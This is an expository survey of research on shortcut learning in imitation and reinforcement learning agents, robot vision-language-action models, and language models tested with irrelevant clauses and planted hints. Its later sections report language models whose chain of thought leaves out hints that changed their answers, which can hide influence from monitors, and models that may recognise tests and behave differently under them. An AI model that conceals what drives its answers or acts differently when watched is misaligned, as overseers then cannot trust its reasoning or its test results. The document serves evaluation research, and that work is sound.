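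An invented example shows how accurate the wrong rule can be. Suppose a demonstration has 1,000 frames, and the driver stops ten times, braking for ten frames each time. The light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in the first frame of each stop, when the light is still off, and in the first frame after each stop, when the light is still on. That makes 20 errors, so the rule predicts 98% of the driver's actions. But a car that follows the rule starts with the light off, so it never brakes.

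Testing the network on new demonstrations doesn't reveal the problem, because the expert drives in those too. Someone who is braking usually keeps braking, so the expert's last action predicts both the brake light and the next action. When the network drives, its own actions control the light. A trip-wire test would include a lure, an empty road with the light on, and a target, a pedestrian in front of the car with the light off.

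### Policies that could see their last action

De Haan and colleagues used two simulated control tasks (driving a car up a hill and making a one-legged robot hop) and three Atari games (Pong, Enduro and UpNDown). One group of policies received the previous action as an extra input number in the control tasks and as a digit on the screen in the Atari games. The comparison group received a random number instead in the control tasks and the ordinary screen in the Atari games.

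The policies that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward, or never earned it. In Pong, they predicted unseen demonstrations better than the comparison group but scored worse when they played.

The researchers also point to earlier results by Wang and colleagues, who trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Some of these policies received the car's past positions:

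| | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen demonstrations | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Overfitting to the training demonstrations can't easily explain this, because the policy with past positions also did better on unseen demonstrations. Causal confusion fits the results, but the error margins for interventions and collisions are wide. A direct test would give the policy false past positions and check whether its driving changes.

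To find the right cues, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs. During training, they masked a random subset at each step and told the network which inputs it had. With n inputs, there are 2^n subsets. They compressed each Pong screen into 30 numbers, which gives over a billion subsets, far too many to try. They therefore tried a few and assumed that each input adds or subtracts a fixed amount:

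estimated reward for a subset = constant + Σ (weight of input i), summed over the inputs in the subset

On the two control tasks, the method found the true causes within tens of trial episodes. In Pong, the chosen policy matched one that had learned from compressed screens without the digit. The researchers then randomised the inputs that the method had rejected and converted the result back into pictures. Only the digit changed, while the ball and paddles stayed the same, which showed that the method had correctly rejected the digit.

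### Habits that create their own cues

In the brake light example, the expert's behaviour creates the misleading correlation, but an agent that learns from rewards can create one by itself. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. As an agent settles into a routine, it sees fewer kinds of situation, and features that are unrelated in general can become perfectly correlated along its usual path.

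The main example is a small maze, a corridor two cells high with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that indicates which goal to reach. The right goal earns 1 point, the wrong one loses 1, and each step subtracts 0.1. The agent always knows its location and can remember the signal.

A trained agent goes up after a green signal and along the top row, or down after a purple signal and along the bottom row. From then on, it can forget the signal, because its row always matches the right goal. If the tester puts it in the top row regardless of the signal, and both signals are equally common, the row tells it nothing:

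reward for choosing green from the top row, on the usual path = +1

average reward for the same choice after a forced move = ½ × (+1) + ½ × (−1) = 0

(Both figures leave out the penalty for steps.) Suau and colleagues added ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slip from one row to the other. After a slip, an agent that remembers the signal can still reach the right goal, but an agent that chooses a goal based on its current row always heads for the wrong one.

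They trained agents with PPO, which learns only from its current policy's experience, and with DQN, which uses a replay buffer. Across ten random seeds, the PPO agents at first improved in both the normal and icy mazes, but their reward in the icy maze fell once they settled on a route. DQN agents with a buffer of 100,000 steps did well in both, but those with a buffer of 10,000 steps also got worse in the icy maze. In Breakout, by contrast, DQN agents with smaller buffers had done better with recoloured bricks, so a large buffer doesn't protect against every kind of change.

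Unfamiliar input is a less plausible alternative explanation here than in the Atari tests, because every location in the icy maze also exists in the normal one and only the sequence of locations is unusual. The researchers also examined what the PPO network had learned and report that it did not use information it needed.

Nobody had placed anything misleading in this maze, unlike in CoinRun, which had the coin. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a follow-up paper, draws a similar contrast with imitation learning, where the agent plays no part in creating the correlation. A tester who checks only for suspicious objects would miss this kind of shortcut. Random actions during training can help, because they push the agent off its usual path. When random actions replaced 20% of the PPO agents' choices, the agents' reward on the ice no longer fell. But this failed in another maze, where an agent had to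 fetch a key before going to a door.

### Searching for confusion before deployment

Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, adapted the masked policies of de Haan and colleagues to agents that learn from rewards. Their method looks for causal confusion before anyone deploys the agent:

1. Find critical states, where the agent's value function is higher than in any state it can reach in one step. These often come just before a large reward.
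2. Train a second network that can act on different subsets of the features.
3. Start from each critical state and change one feature at a time. Keep only the changes that lead to states the agent has rarely or never seen.
4. Run the agent from each changed state for a few steps, then do the same with each masked policy.
5. Flag the state if a masked policy earns much more than the agent.
6. Have a person examine the flagged states and decide which features the agent should use there, then retrain it.

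In step 3, the method scores a state seen n times as 1 ÷ √n, and a state never seen as 1. The researchers required a score above 0.9, which only states seen once or never can reach. Step 5 excludes impossible tests, because if a change makes the task unsolvable, every policy fails and the method raises no flag.

In the first test, a taxi had to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination. A description of the passenger usually indicated the destination too. Gajcin and Dusparic scrambled the destination during training so that the agent would rely on the description. Their method found 16 critical states, tried about nine changes in each, and flagged the four in which the taxi was about to drop off the passenger. A policy that ignored the description did much better in those four states.

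In the second test, a car had learned to copy the vehicle ahead and ignore the traffic light. Of two critical states, the method flagged the one in which the light was red but the vehicle ahead drove on. In that state, the car ran the light, but it stopped when controlled by a policy that ignored the other vehicle's action. After the researchers retrained both agents to use the right features, the method flagged nothing.

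These results show that the method can find a planted fault in a small world, but they are weaker evidence that it can find faults nobody planted. The researchers tried only four of 32 possible feature subsets for the taxi and three of 64 for the car, and the subsets they tried included the right one. Unfamiliar inputs could also mislead the method. When the destination no longer matches the description, the combination is new to an agent that sees both, but a policy that can't see the description gets no unfamiliar input. The method also uses the agent's own value function to pick critical states, and the CoinRun agents showed that a value function can learn to assign high value to the wrong thing.

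### Robots that grasp at nothing

Vision-language-action models are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually start with a network trained on images and text, then train it further on robot demonstrations. Many report results on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting groceries in a basket. Its test tasks differ from the training tasks only by tiny shifts in where the objects start, so a robot can succeed either by finding the object it was asked for or by repeating a motion it learned in training.

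In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed a task in which a robot had to pick up a bottle of salad dressing. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed on empty air where the bottle usually stood. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the robot grasped the soup. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", it made almost the same movements as before and picked up the dressing. These are individual examples, and the researchers give no rates.

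Other tests do measure how often robots act when the target is absent. *InstructMove* (2026) tested π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, in 100 scenes. When the instruction named an object that was not there, the robot still reached for some object in 99% of scenes and lifted one in 66%. The rates were nearly the same with no instruction. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) put a single object on the table and asked for a different one, with 20 trials for each pair. It describes the robots' grasping as almost unconditional.

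A robot that grabs something when its target is absent may still be responding to the instruction. In the *InstructMove* scenes, π0.5 could use an instruction to find a different object that was present. Its training may never have included examples of staying still. Moving the target is a fairer test than removing it, because the robot can still do what it was told.

### Moving the target and changing the scene

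Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models with seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates in percent for five of the models and five of the changes:

| Model | No change | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Instruction reworded | New background | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 25.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 92.4 | 77.1 |
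| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 67.7 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 80.0 | 34.3 |

A failure after the camera moves may only mean that the whole picture has become unfamiliar. The results for objects are more specific. Fei and colleagues tested the two changes in the last column separately. Adding objects to the table did little harm to five of the ten models, but performance dropped significantly when the target moved. The added objects serve as a control because they also change the scene.

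They also blacked out the cameras. With every camera black, success fell almost to zero, so the robots were not simply replaying a motion. With only the main camera black, three models that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, recorded where the gripper first closed, because success rates don't show where a failed robot was heading. They swapped the positions of the requested object and another one, then tested six models. Five went almost always to the place where the requested object had stood in training, which now held the wrong object. π0.5 usually did so too, but it reached the right object in 42 of its 200 trials. Robots merely confused by an unfamiliar picture would probably have missed in various directions.

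### Blank and swapped instructions

When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on tasks that normally name an object to pick up. Its success fell sharply only on long tasks with several stages. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) also found that models kept high success rates without an instruction. In many LIBERO scenes, the robot has only performed one task, so it can identify the task from the scene alone.

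If the instruction names a different object in the same scene, the robot needs the words to know which task to do. When Fei and colleagues changed instructions this way, success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports the same tendency in four newer models, including π0.5.

But a robot that goes to the wrong place has not always ignored the instruction. Zhang and colleagues used scenes in which three explanations predict three different destinations:

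| What guides the arm | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| The familiar scene | The place used in the scene's original task |
| A memory linked to the words | The place where the requested object stood in training |
| The object itself | The requested object's current place |

OpenVLA-OFT and two smaller models responded to the scene, while π0, π0-FAST and, in most trials, π0.5 went to the place they had learned to associate with the words. All six would have scored the same on a test that recorded only success or failure.

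Words can also trigger a movement directly. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a model, GR00T-N1.6, that learned to move down when it read "red" because the red object was at the bottom in training. It followed every instruction about positions but only 5% of those that required it to identify an object.

### Attention that follows the object while the arm does not

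Zhang and colleagues then used the models' attention weights to measure how strongly the words for an object attended to each part of the camera image. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of π0.5's attention on the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%. In π0 and π0-FAST, attention did not follow the bottle. π0 and π0.5 made the same mistake, but only π0.5 appeared to have located the object.

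To find out whether π0.5 used this information, the researchers blocked connections inside the network. Instructions can affect the arm by two routes. On the image route, the network combines the words with the image, and the part that produces movements then reads the result. On the direct route, that part reads the words themselves. The researchers blocked each route separately and left the image and instruction unchanged. They also used a stricter count, which left out cases where the moved object stood in another object's training place:

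| Version of π0.5 | Reached the moved object, out of 200 trials |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 29 |
| Image route blocked | 0 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 |

The image route therefore helped the robot find the object, and the direct route led it back to the remembered place. With the direct route blocked, the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials in the original scenes, so the block had not changed its ordinary performance. These results are much stronger evidence than the attention weights alone.

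In the same experiment, blocking the direct route more than doubled the number of correct reaches, but the movement-producing part's attention weights on the object hardly changed. Someone who compared only those weights would have wrongly expected little difference in behaviour.

The researchers used their finding to correct the robot as it moved. If v is the movement update that the network predicts, their method replaces it with

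corrected v = v + 5 × (effect of the image route) − (effect of the direct route)

where each effect is the difference between v with and without that route. For the image route, they blocked only the main camera's access to the object's name. Across ten tasks with swapped objects, the share of trials in which π0.5 reached the right object rose from 22.0% to 52.6%, and its success rate rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. The correction did not help with a bottle of barbecue sauce, and attention had shown little preference for the sauce when the instruction named it. The figures may be slightly flattering, because the researchers chose the multiplier using some of the starting positions that they later tested.

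*DTP* (2026) offers weaker evidence about attention. Three models attended more to irrelevant parts of the image in failed trials than in successful ones (p < 0.001). This could have caused the failures, but a robot that has already dropped an object may also attend to different things as a result.

### Where newer models do better

π0.5 copes with moved objects better than the older models do. Zhou and colleagues found that OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once the target had moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator, while π0.5 kept some success up to about 0.4. Zhang and colleagues measured success rates on three groups of LIBERO tasks after moving the objects:

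| Model | Original tasks | Objects moved: "Object" tasks | Objects moved: "Goal" tasks | Objects moved: "Spatial" tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.8% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 0.2% | 14.0% | 8.4% |
| π0.5 | 96.7% | 16.6% | 33.2% | 45.2% |
| π0.5 with the correction | 95.2% | 40.8% | 40.8% | 52.4% |

More varied training also helps. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 demonstrations with changed scenes, and its overall success on their tests rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera was moved, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the arm started in a new position. The training included the same kinds of change as the test, so these gains may not extend to other kinds.

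*ΔWAM* (2026) reports that a newer model scored 87.8% on the LIBERO-Plus tests, 2.1 points above π0.5. The model succeeded in 96.2% of trials where the arm started in a new position. No model in the 2025 comparison had exceeded 50.3% on these trials. The paper reports that changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of objects remain difficult.

A policy can get these high scores while still relying on the shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5 succeeded in 85.8% of the LIBERO-Plus trials with added or moved objects, but in only 16.6% when the requested object had swapped places with another. The language test in LIBERO-Plus rewords the instruction without changing the task, so a robot that ignores the words and recognises the scene can pass it.

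## Language-model agents given irrelevant text and planted hints

A language model works mainly with text, so a tester can plant a stimulus by adding a sentence to a question, hinting at the answer, or placing an item on a web page. The tester then observes the model's answer or its actions, such as a search or a click. The tester still needs targets, lures and controls. Yang and colleagues ran a test of this kind with an irrelevant tag, which set off pointless web searches.

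Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives testers a new kind of evidence. Like attention data, this text, called a chain of thought, seems to show what the model relied on, and testers can check it against what the model does.

### Words that go with the right answer

Text contains spurious features much like the position of the lamp in the door example. Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*, mention a well-known collection of film reviews in which the word "Spielberg" appears mostly in positive ones. A network that learns from these reviews may come to treat the name itself as praise. They measure how well such a feature predicts a label like this:

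predictivity = probability that the label is "positive", given that the review contains "Spielberg"

How well a feature predicts the label is a fact about the training data, so it can't show which of two equally predictive features a model will learn. Suppose every training example is either code with Spanish comments or English prose. A model can sort them by language or by the presence of code. Testing it on code with English comments and on Spanish prose would show which it uses.

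A tester who repeats this with many pairs of features can give each feature a strength, much as Brown and Young gave each object in their mazes a score. The bigger the difference in strength, the more reliably the model should follow the stronger feature. A feature that shows in almost every word, such as the language, is probably stronger than one that depends on meaning, such as whether a claim is true. If so, a model trained to detect false statements may instead learn an easier feature whenever one also fits the examples.

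### A clause that should change nothing

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2025), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh-Vahid and colleagues tested mathematical reasoning by adding a clause to a maths problem that sounds relevant but leaves the answer unchanged. In an invented example, a baker makes 12 loaves in the morning and 8 in the afternoon, three of the loaves are slightly burnt, and the question is how many she made. The answer is 20. A model that answers 17 has wrongly subtracted the burnt loaves.

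Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWEET*, ran this test on five models that write out long chains of thought. They used five sets of problems, from school level to competition level, and had another language model write the clauses. They then edited each model to make it less sensitive to the clause. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five sets:

| Model | Original problem | With the clause | Original, after editing | With the clause, after editing |
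|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.6 | 34.5 | 52.8 | 51.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.1 | 56.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0 | 46.1 | 63.3 | 61.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.4 | 66.4 | 78.1 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.7 | 65.6 | 74.0 | 73.0 |
| Average | 65.2 | 53.7 | 67.2 | 65.5 |

The clause lowered every model's score by at least 9 points. These models are small by 2026 standards, so the figures don't show how often leading models make such mistakes.

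The drop also doesn't show that the models used the clause in their calculations. Each response was limited to 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a model that kept reconsidering the clause could reach the limit before it answered. Fu and colleagues tried a crude remedy that doesn't target the clause: they stopped the reasoning after 4,096 tokens and asked for the answer. Average accuracy with the clause rose from 53.7% to 62.4%, while accuracy on the original problems hardly changed. This gain is about three quarters of the improvement from editing the models, so much of the harm may have come from overlong reasoning.

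### Where the models attended

To find out what happens inside the models, Fu and colleagues collected, for each model, up to 20 problems that it solved only without the clause. They gave the model the same written reasoning twice, once after the original problem and once after the version with the clause, and found the places where its predictions of the next token differed most. They averaged the differences in the network's internal activity at these places to get a list of numbers, d, which they call a direction.

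They also looked up which words each direction makes more likely. "Also", "given" and "additionally" ranked near the top, which suggests that the direction marks the point where the model takes up an extra condition.

Next they measured attention, comparing the places in each response where the direction was most active with control places about as far along in the same response. They matched the positions because attention to the problem fades as the response gets longer. In all five models, attention to the clause was 1.6 to 3.5 times as high at the active places as at the controls. For the rest of the problem and for the model's own earlier text, the ratios were between 0.92 and 1.06. The extra attention to the clause was strongest in the later layers, and in four of the models attention to the clause peaked at about five to six times the control level.

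The controls rule out the possibility that these places attend more to everything, which makes this much better evidence than an attention heatmap alone. But some of the attention may come from reasoning that correctly dismisses the clause, since the direction's top words in two of the models included "unrelated".

### What the editing confirmed

The edit subtracts the part of a neuron's output that lies along d, the same kind of subtraction that removed the buzzsaw feature from the CoinRun agent. Fu and colleagues applied it to a quarter of the neurons that pushed the network's activity along d. With this edit alone, average accuracy on problems with the clause rose from 53.7% to 63.5%, and accuracy on the original problems stayed at about 65%. The share of responses that repeated wording from the clause fell from 63.9% to 14.4%.

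The full method includes a second edit, which changes the attention heads using a direction based on whole responses. When the clause was present, this edit on its own raised accuracy to 61.1%, but 63.5% of the responses still repeated the clause. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't show whether an edit has stopped a model from taking up the clause, so the researchers needed to measure repeated wording to tell the two edits apart.

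They also had a language model judge which of two responses devoted a smaller share of its reasoning to the clause. It chose the first edit in 51.6% of comparisons and the unedited model in 4.4%. In another 42%, its choice changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two responses. Counting repeated phrases is cruder, but the result doesn't depend on the order of the responses.

The editing confirms that the direction contributes to taking up the clause and to the errors that follow, but not that the extra attention causes them. Both edits change the outputs of parts of the network, not the attention weights, and Fu and colleagues report no measurement of attention after the edits. A more direct test would block attention from the active places to the clause, as Zhang and colleagues blocked connections in the robot model π0.5, and check whether the model gets the answer right. Blocking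 the same number of control places would show whether the damage from blocking matters.

The test also needs targets, meaning added conditions that change the answer. A model that ignored every added condition would pass the current test, but it would fail if the added condition were that the baker made three more loaves in the evening. The original problems are a partial check because they contain conditions that matter. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on them fell by 2.7 points after the edits, so it may have lost some information it needed. Adding relevant clauses of the same length would measure any such loss directly.

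### The dispute over attention weights

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain what a language network does. Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), took trained text classifiers and looked for other attention weights that would lead to nearly the same prediction. They often found weights that emphasised quite different words.

For example, suppose three words have contents of 5, 5 and 1. Weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give a weighted sum of 4.6, and so do weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, although the emphasis has moved from the first word to the second. Contents can be this similar because earlier layers mix each word with its neighbours, as in Zhou and colleagues' network for beer reviews.

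Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that a trained network can't set its attention weights freely for each sentence, because it computes them with parts that were trained together with the rest of the network. Substituting different weights by hand shows that another account of the prediction is possible, but it doesn't make the network's own weights meaningless. They also recommended making every weight equal to check whether attention matters for the task at all. On some tasks, the classifiers did about as well with equal weights.

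Much of the disagreement is about what "explanation" should mean. For a trip-wire test, the practical question is whether changing the attention changes the behaviour, which depends on the network. In Mott and colleagues' Seaquest agent, all information about the image had to pass through a single attention step. The models in the clause test have dozens of layers, each with many sets of attention weights, and information about the clause can reach the answer through other words. A high ratio shows that certain places drew on the clause more than similar places did, but not what they took from it or whether the answer depended on it.

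### Hints that point to a wrong answer

A model's chain of thought is readable, but it may leave out what the model is responding to. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted hints in multiple-choice questions and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned a hint that had changed the answer. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) gives the rates as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. When reinforcement learning made a model use such hints more, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

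Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose developers have released them for anyone to download. The 498 questions covered general knowledge and graduate-level science. Each model first answered a question without a hint, then with each of six hints that all favoured the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as having influenced the model if the answer changed to the one it favoured, and calculated

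faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

| Hint | Influenced answers | Faithfulness rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A tag lists this as the correct answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
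| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The sixth hint moved the wrong answer to the top of the list. Young left it out of this comparison because it rarely worked and added no text that could come up in the reasoning.

The hints changed between 20.2% and 44.6% of a model's answers on average. The faithfulness rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not clearly more faithful than smaller ones.

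DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the figure that Chen and colleagues had reported. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier test, and the new criterion was broader. Even within Young's data, the score depends on the judge. The table uses the judgements of Claude Sonnet 4, which gave an overall rate of 69.7%. A second method, which searched for key phrases and sent only unclear cases to a panel of language models, gave 82.6%. For the professor hint, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 53.9% and the second method gave 97.3%. A chain of thought can easily mention the professor without presenting the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer.

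### Coincidences and short answers

Some answers counted as influenced by the hint may have changed for other reasons. A model that is unsure about a hard question may change its answer whenever the wording changes, and it will sometimes switch to the hinted answer by chance. Its reasoning can't truthfully report an influence that didn't exist, so these cases lower the measured faithfulness rate. Suppose 100 answers change to the hinted one, 20 of them by coincidence, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 64 of the other 80. The measured rate is 64%, but the rate for answers the hint changed is 80%.

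Counting how often answers change to a wrong option that the hint did not point to would help estimate how common these coincidences are. *CRoS* (2026) describes a design that avoids most of them. It uses only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint and leaves out the multiple-choice options, so the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.

Young also compared the chains of thought with the final answers users see. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for exactly one answer, and a reply that gives only a letter can't mention the hint. Either way, someone who reads only the final answers will miss most of these cases.

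### Influence without a mention

A hint can also shape a chain of thought that never mentions it. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested three small models on multi-step reasoning questions. By the usual measure, at least 80% of the chains of thought were unfaithful. The researchers then examined these cases in other ways.

In one test, the researchers replaced the chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning must have contributed to it. This happened in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. They also used causal mediation analysis to separate a hint's influence through the written reasoning from its direct influence on the answer. Some of the influence went through the reasoning even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint. For example, a model might look for arguments that favour the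 hinted answer and then follow them, without mentioning the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that such reasoning is often incomplete rather than unfaithful. To support this, they had the models answer each question many times, and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains of thought would mention the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − (ways to choose k samples that all omit the hint ÷ ways to choose any k samples)

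With the professor hint, one model reached almost 90% at k = 16, while the others stayed below 50%. Extra samples made little difference for hints in tags or visual marks.

The 90% shows that the model can mention the hint, but not that it usually does. If each chain of thought had just a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be 1 − 0.9^16, or 81%. Someone monitoring an agent usually has only the one chain of thought that came with its action.

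A tester can also look for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) does this by checking for logical contradictions. If a model answers yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and yes again when asked whether B is longer than A, at least one of its arguments must be wrong. The paper finds that models trained to write long chains of thought are generally more faithful, though not entirely. The main advantage of a planted hint is that it can identify what caused the answer, which this method can't do.

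Written reasoning needs the same caution as attention data, because an agent may mention a hint that didn't affect its answer or omit one that did. Comparing the answers with and without the hint shows whether it had an effect, and the chain of thought can then suggest how.

### Cues in a user's files

Agents also read emails, notes and search results, where a cue may be less obvious than in a question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 models with cues about what a user would like to hear. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle refugees, and the cue reveals the user's politics. The cue was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails, that implied it. The researchers put the same text in either the user's message or the result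 of a tool the agent appeared to have called.

They asked whether the reasoning stated an intention to tailor the answer, which is stricter than asking whether it mentions the cue. They calculated

unstated adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the intention)

If half of the answers follow the preference and the intention appears in the reasoning for 60% of those, the rate of unstated adoption is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20% of all answers.

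All 15 models stated the intention less often when the cue came from the tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Unstated adoption was 3 to 21 points higher. The models also stated the intention less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. The comparison between the two places is well controlled because the cue is worded identically in both, although only the tool version includes a tool call.

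Part of the gap may come from coincidence, as with the multiple-choice hints. Every scenario exists in two versions with opposite preferences, so a model that always takes the same side agrees with the cue half the time. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out cases where the model took a firm position without any cue. But if a cue in a tool result has less influence on the answer, more of the remaining agreement will be coincidental. In those cases the model doesn't intend to follow the cue, so it has no such intention to state in its reasoning. The tester could instead measure the cue's effect as the difference between how often the model takes one side when the cue favours that side and how often it does so when the cue favours the other.

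Gema and colleagues also measured how much a model's reasoning helps a monitor detect such influence. The monitor, another language model called GPT-5.6-Luna, read transcripts from eight of the models and rated how far each answer was tailored to the user. Its score was the probability that it would rate a tailored answer above one that was not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the reasoning included, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73. The reasoning added only 0.01 to 0.02 to this score when the cue was in the user's message, and made no clear difference when the cue came from a tool. A weaker monitor gained slightly more from the reasoning, between 0.020 and 0.027, wherever the cue was. In this experiment, most of what a monitor could detect was already in the conversation and the answer.

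The researchers asked the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information. This narrowed the gap between the two places in how often a model adopted a cue without mentioning it for seven models, and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the model adopted more cues from the user's message without mentioning them, so a smaller gap was not always an improvement.

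### Planting something on a screen

Some agents operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. A pop-up is a natural stimulus for them, but not every pop-up is a distraction. Consider an invented test in which the agent has to order a particular book from an online shop:

| Planted element | Role in the test | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| A notice that covers the order button | Target | Close the notice, then order |
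| An offer for another book, beside the button | Lure | Order the right book without opening the offer |
| A plain box in the same place as the offer | Control | Order the right book |

The tester would run the same task with and without each element and record the clicks as well as the final order. An agent that opens the offer, goes back and then buys the right book has been distracted, but a score based only on the order would not show the distraction.

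The tester also has to check what the agent receives. Some agents get a screenshot and others get the text behind the page, and a pop-up may appear in one but not the other. An agent that never received the pop-up would seem to have resisted it.

### When a model recognises the test

A language model may recognize a test because the planted stimulus looks artificial or because it has read about similar tests. If it then behaves differently, the results are weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

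Gema and colleagues checked the chains of thought for signs of test awareness. In 11 of their 15 models, fewer than 5% of responses in any condition showed it. With plain summaries in the user's message, the rate was 14.1% for Kimi K2.6 and 12.6% for Inkling. Excluding all responses that showed test awareness barely changed the difference between cues from the user and cues from a tool, so open recognition of the test does not explain that difference.

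However, these rates include only cases where the model wrote that it might be in a test. The same experiment showed that models often leave out what influenced them, so they may recognize tests more often than they say in their chains of thought.

The researchers also told the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning and answers. This changed the gap in unstated adoption by at most 7 percentage points, and not always in the same direction. A model can know about a monitor without suspecting a test, so this is only indirect evidence about test recognition. A tester could plant the same cue in a realistic email thread and in an obviously artificial sentence, then compare the answers. If the answers differ and the model understands both versions equally well, there is a serious possibility that it recognized the test, even if its reasoning never mentions it.
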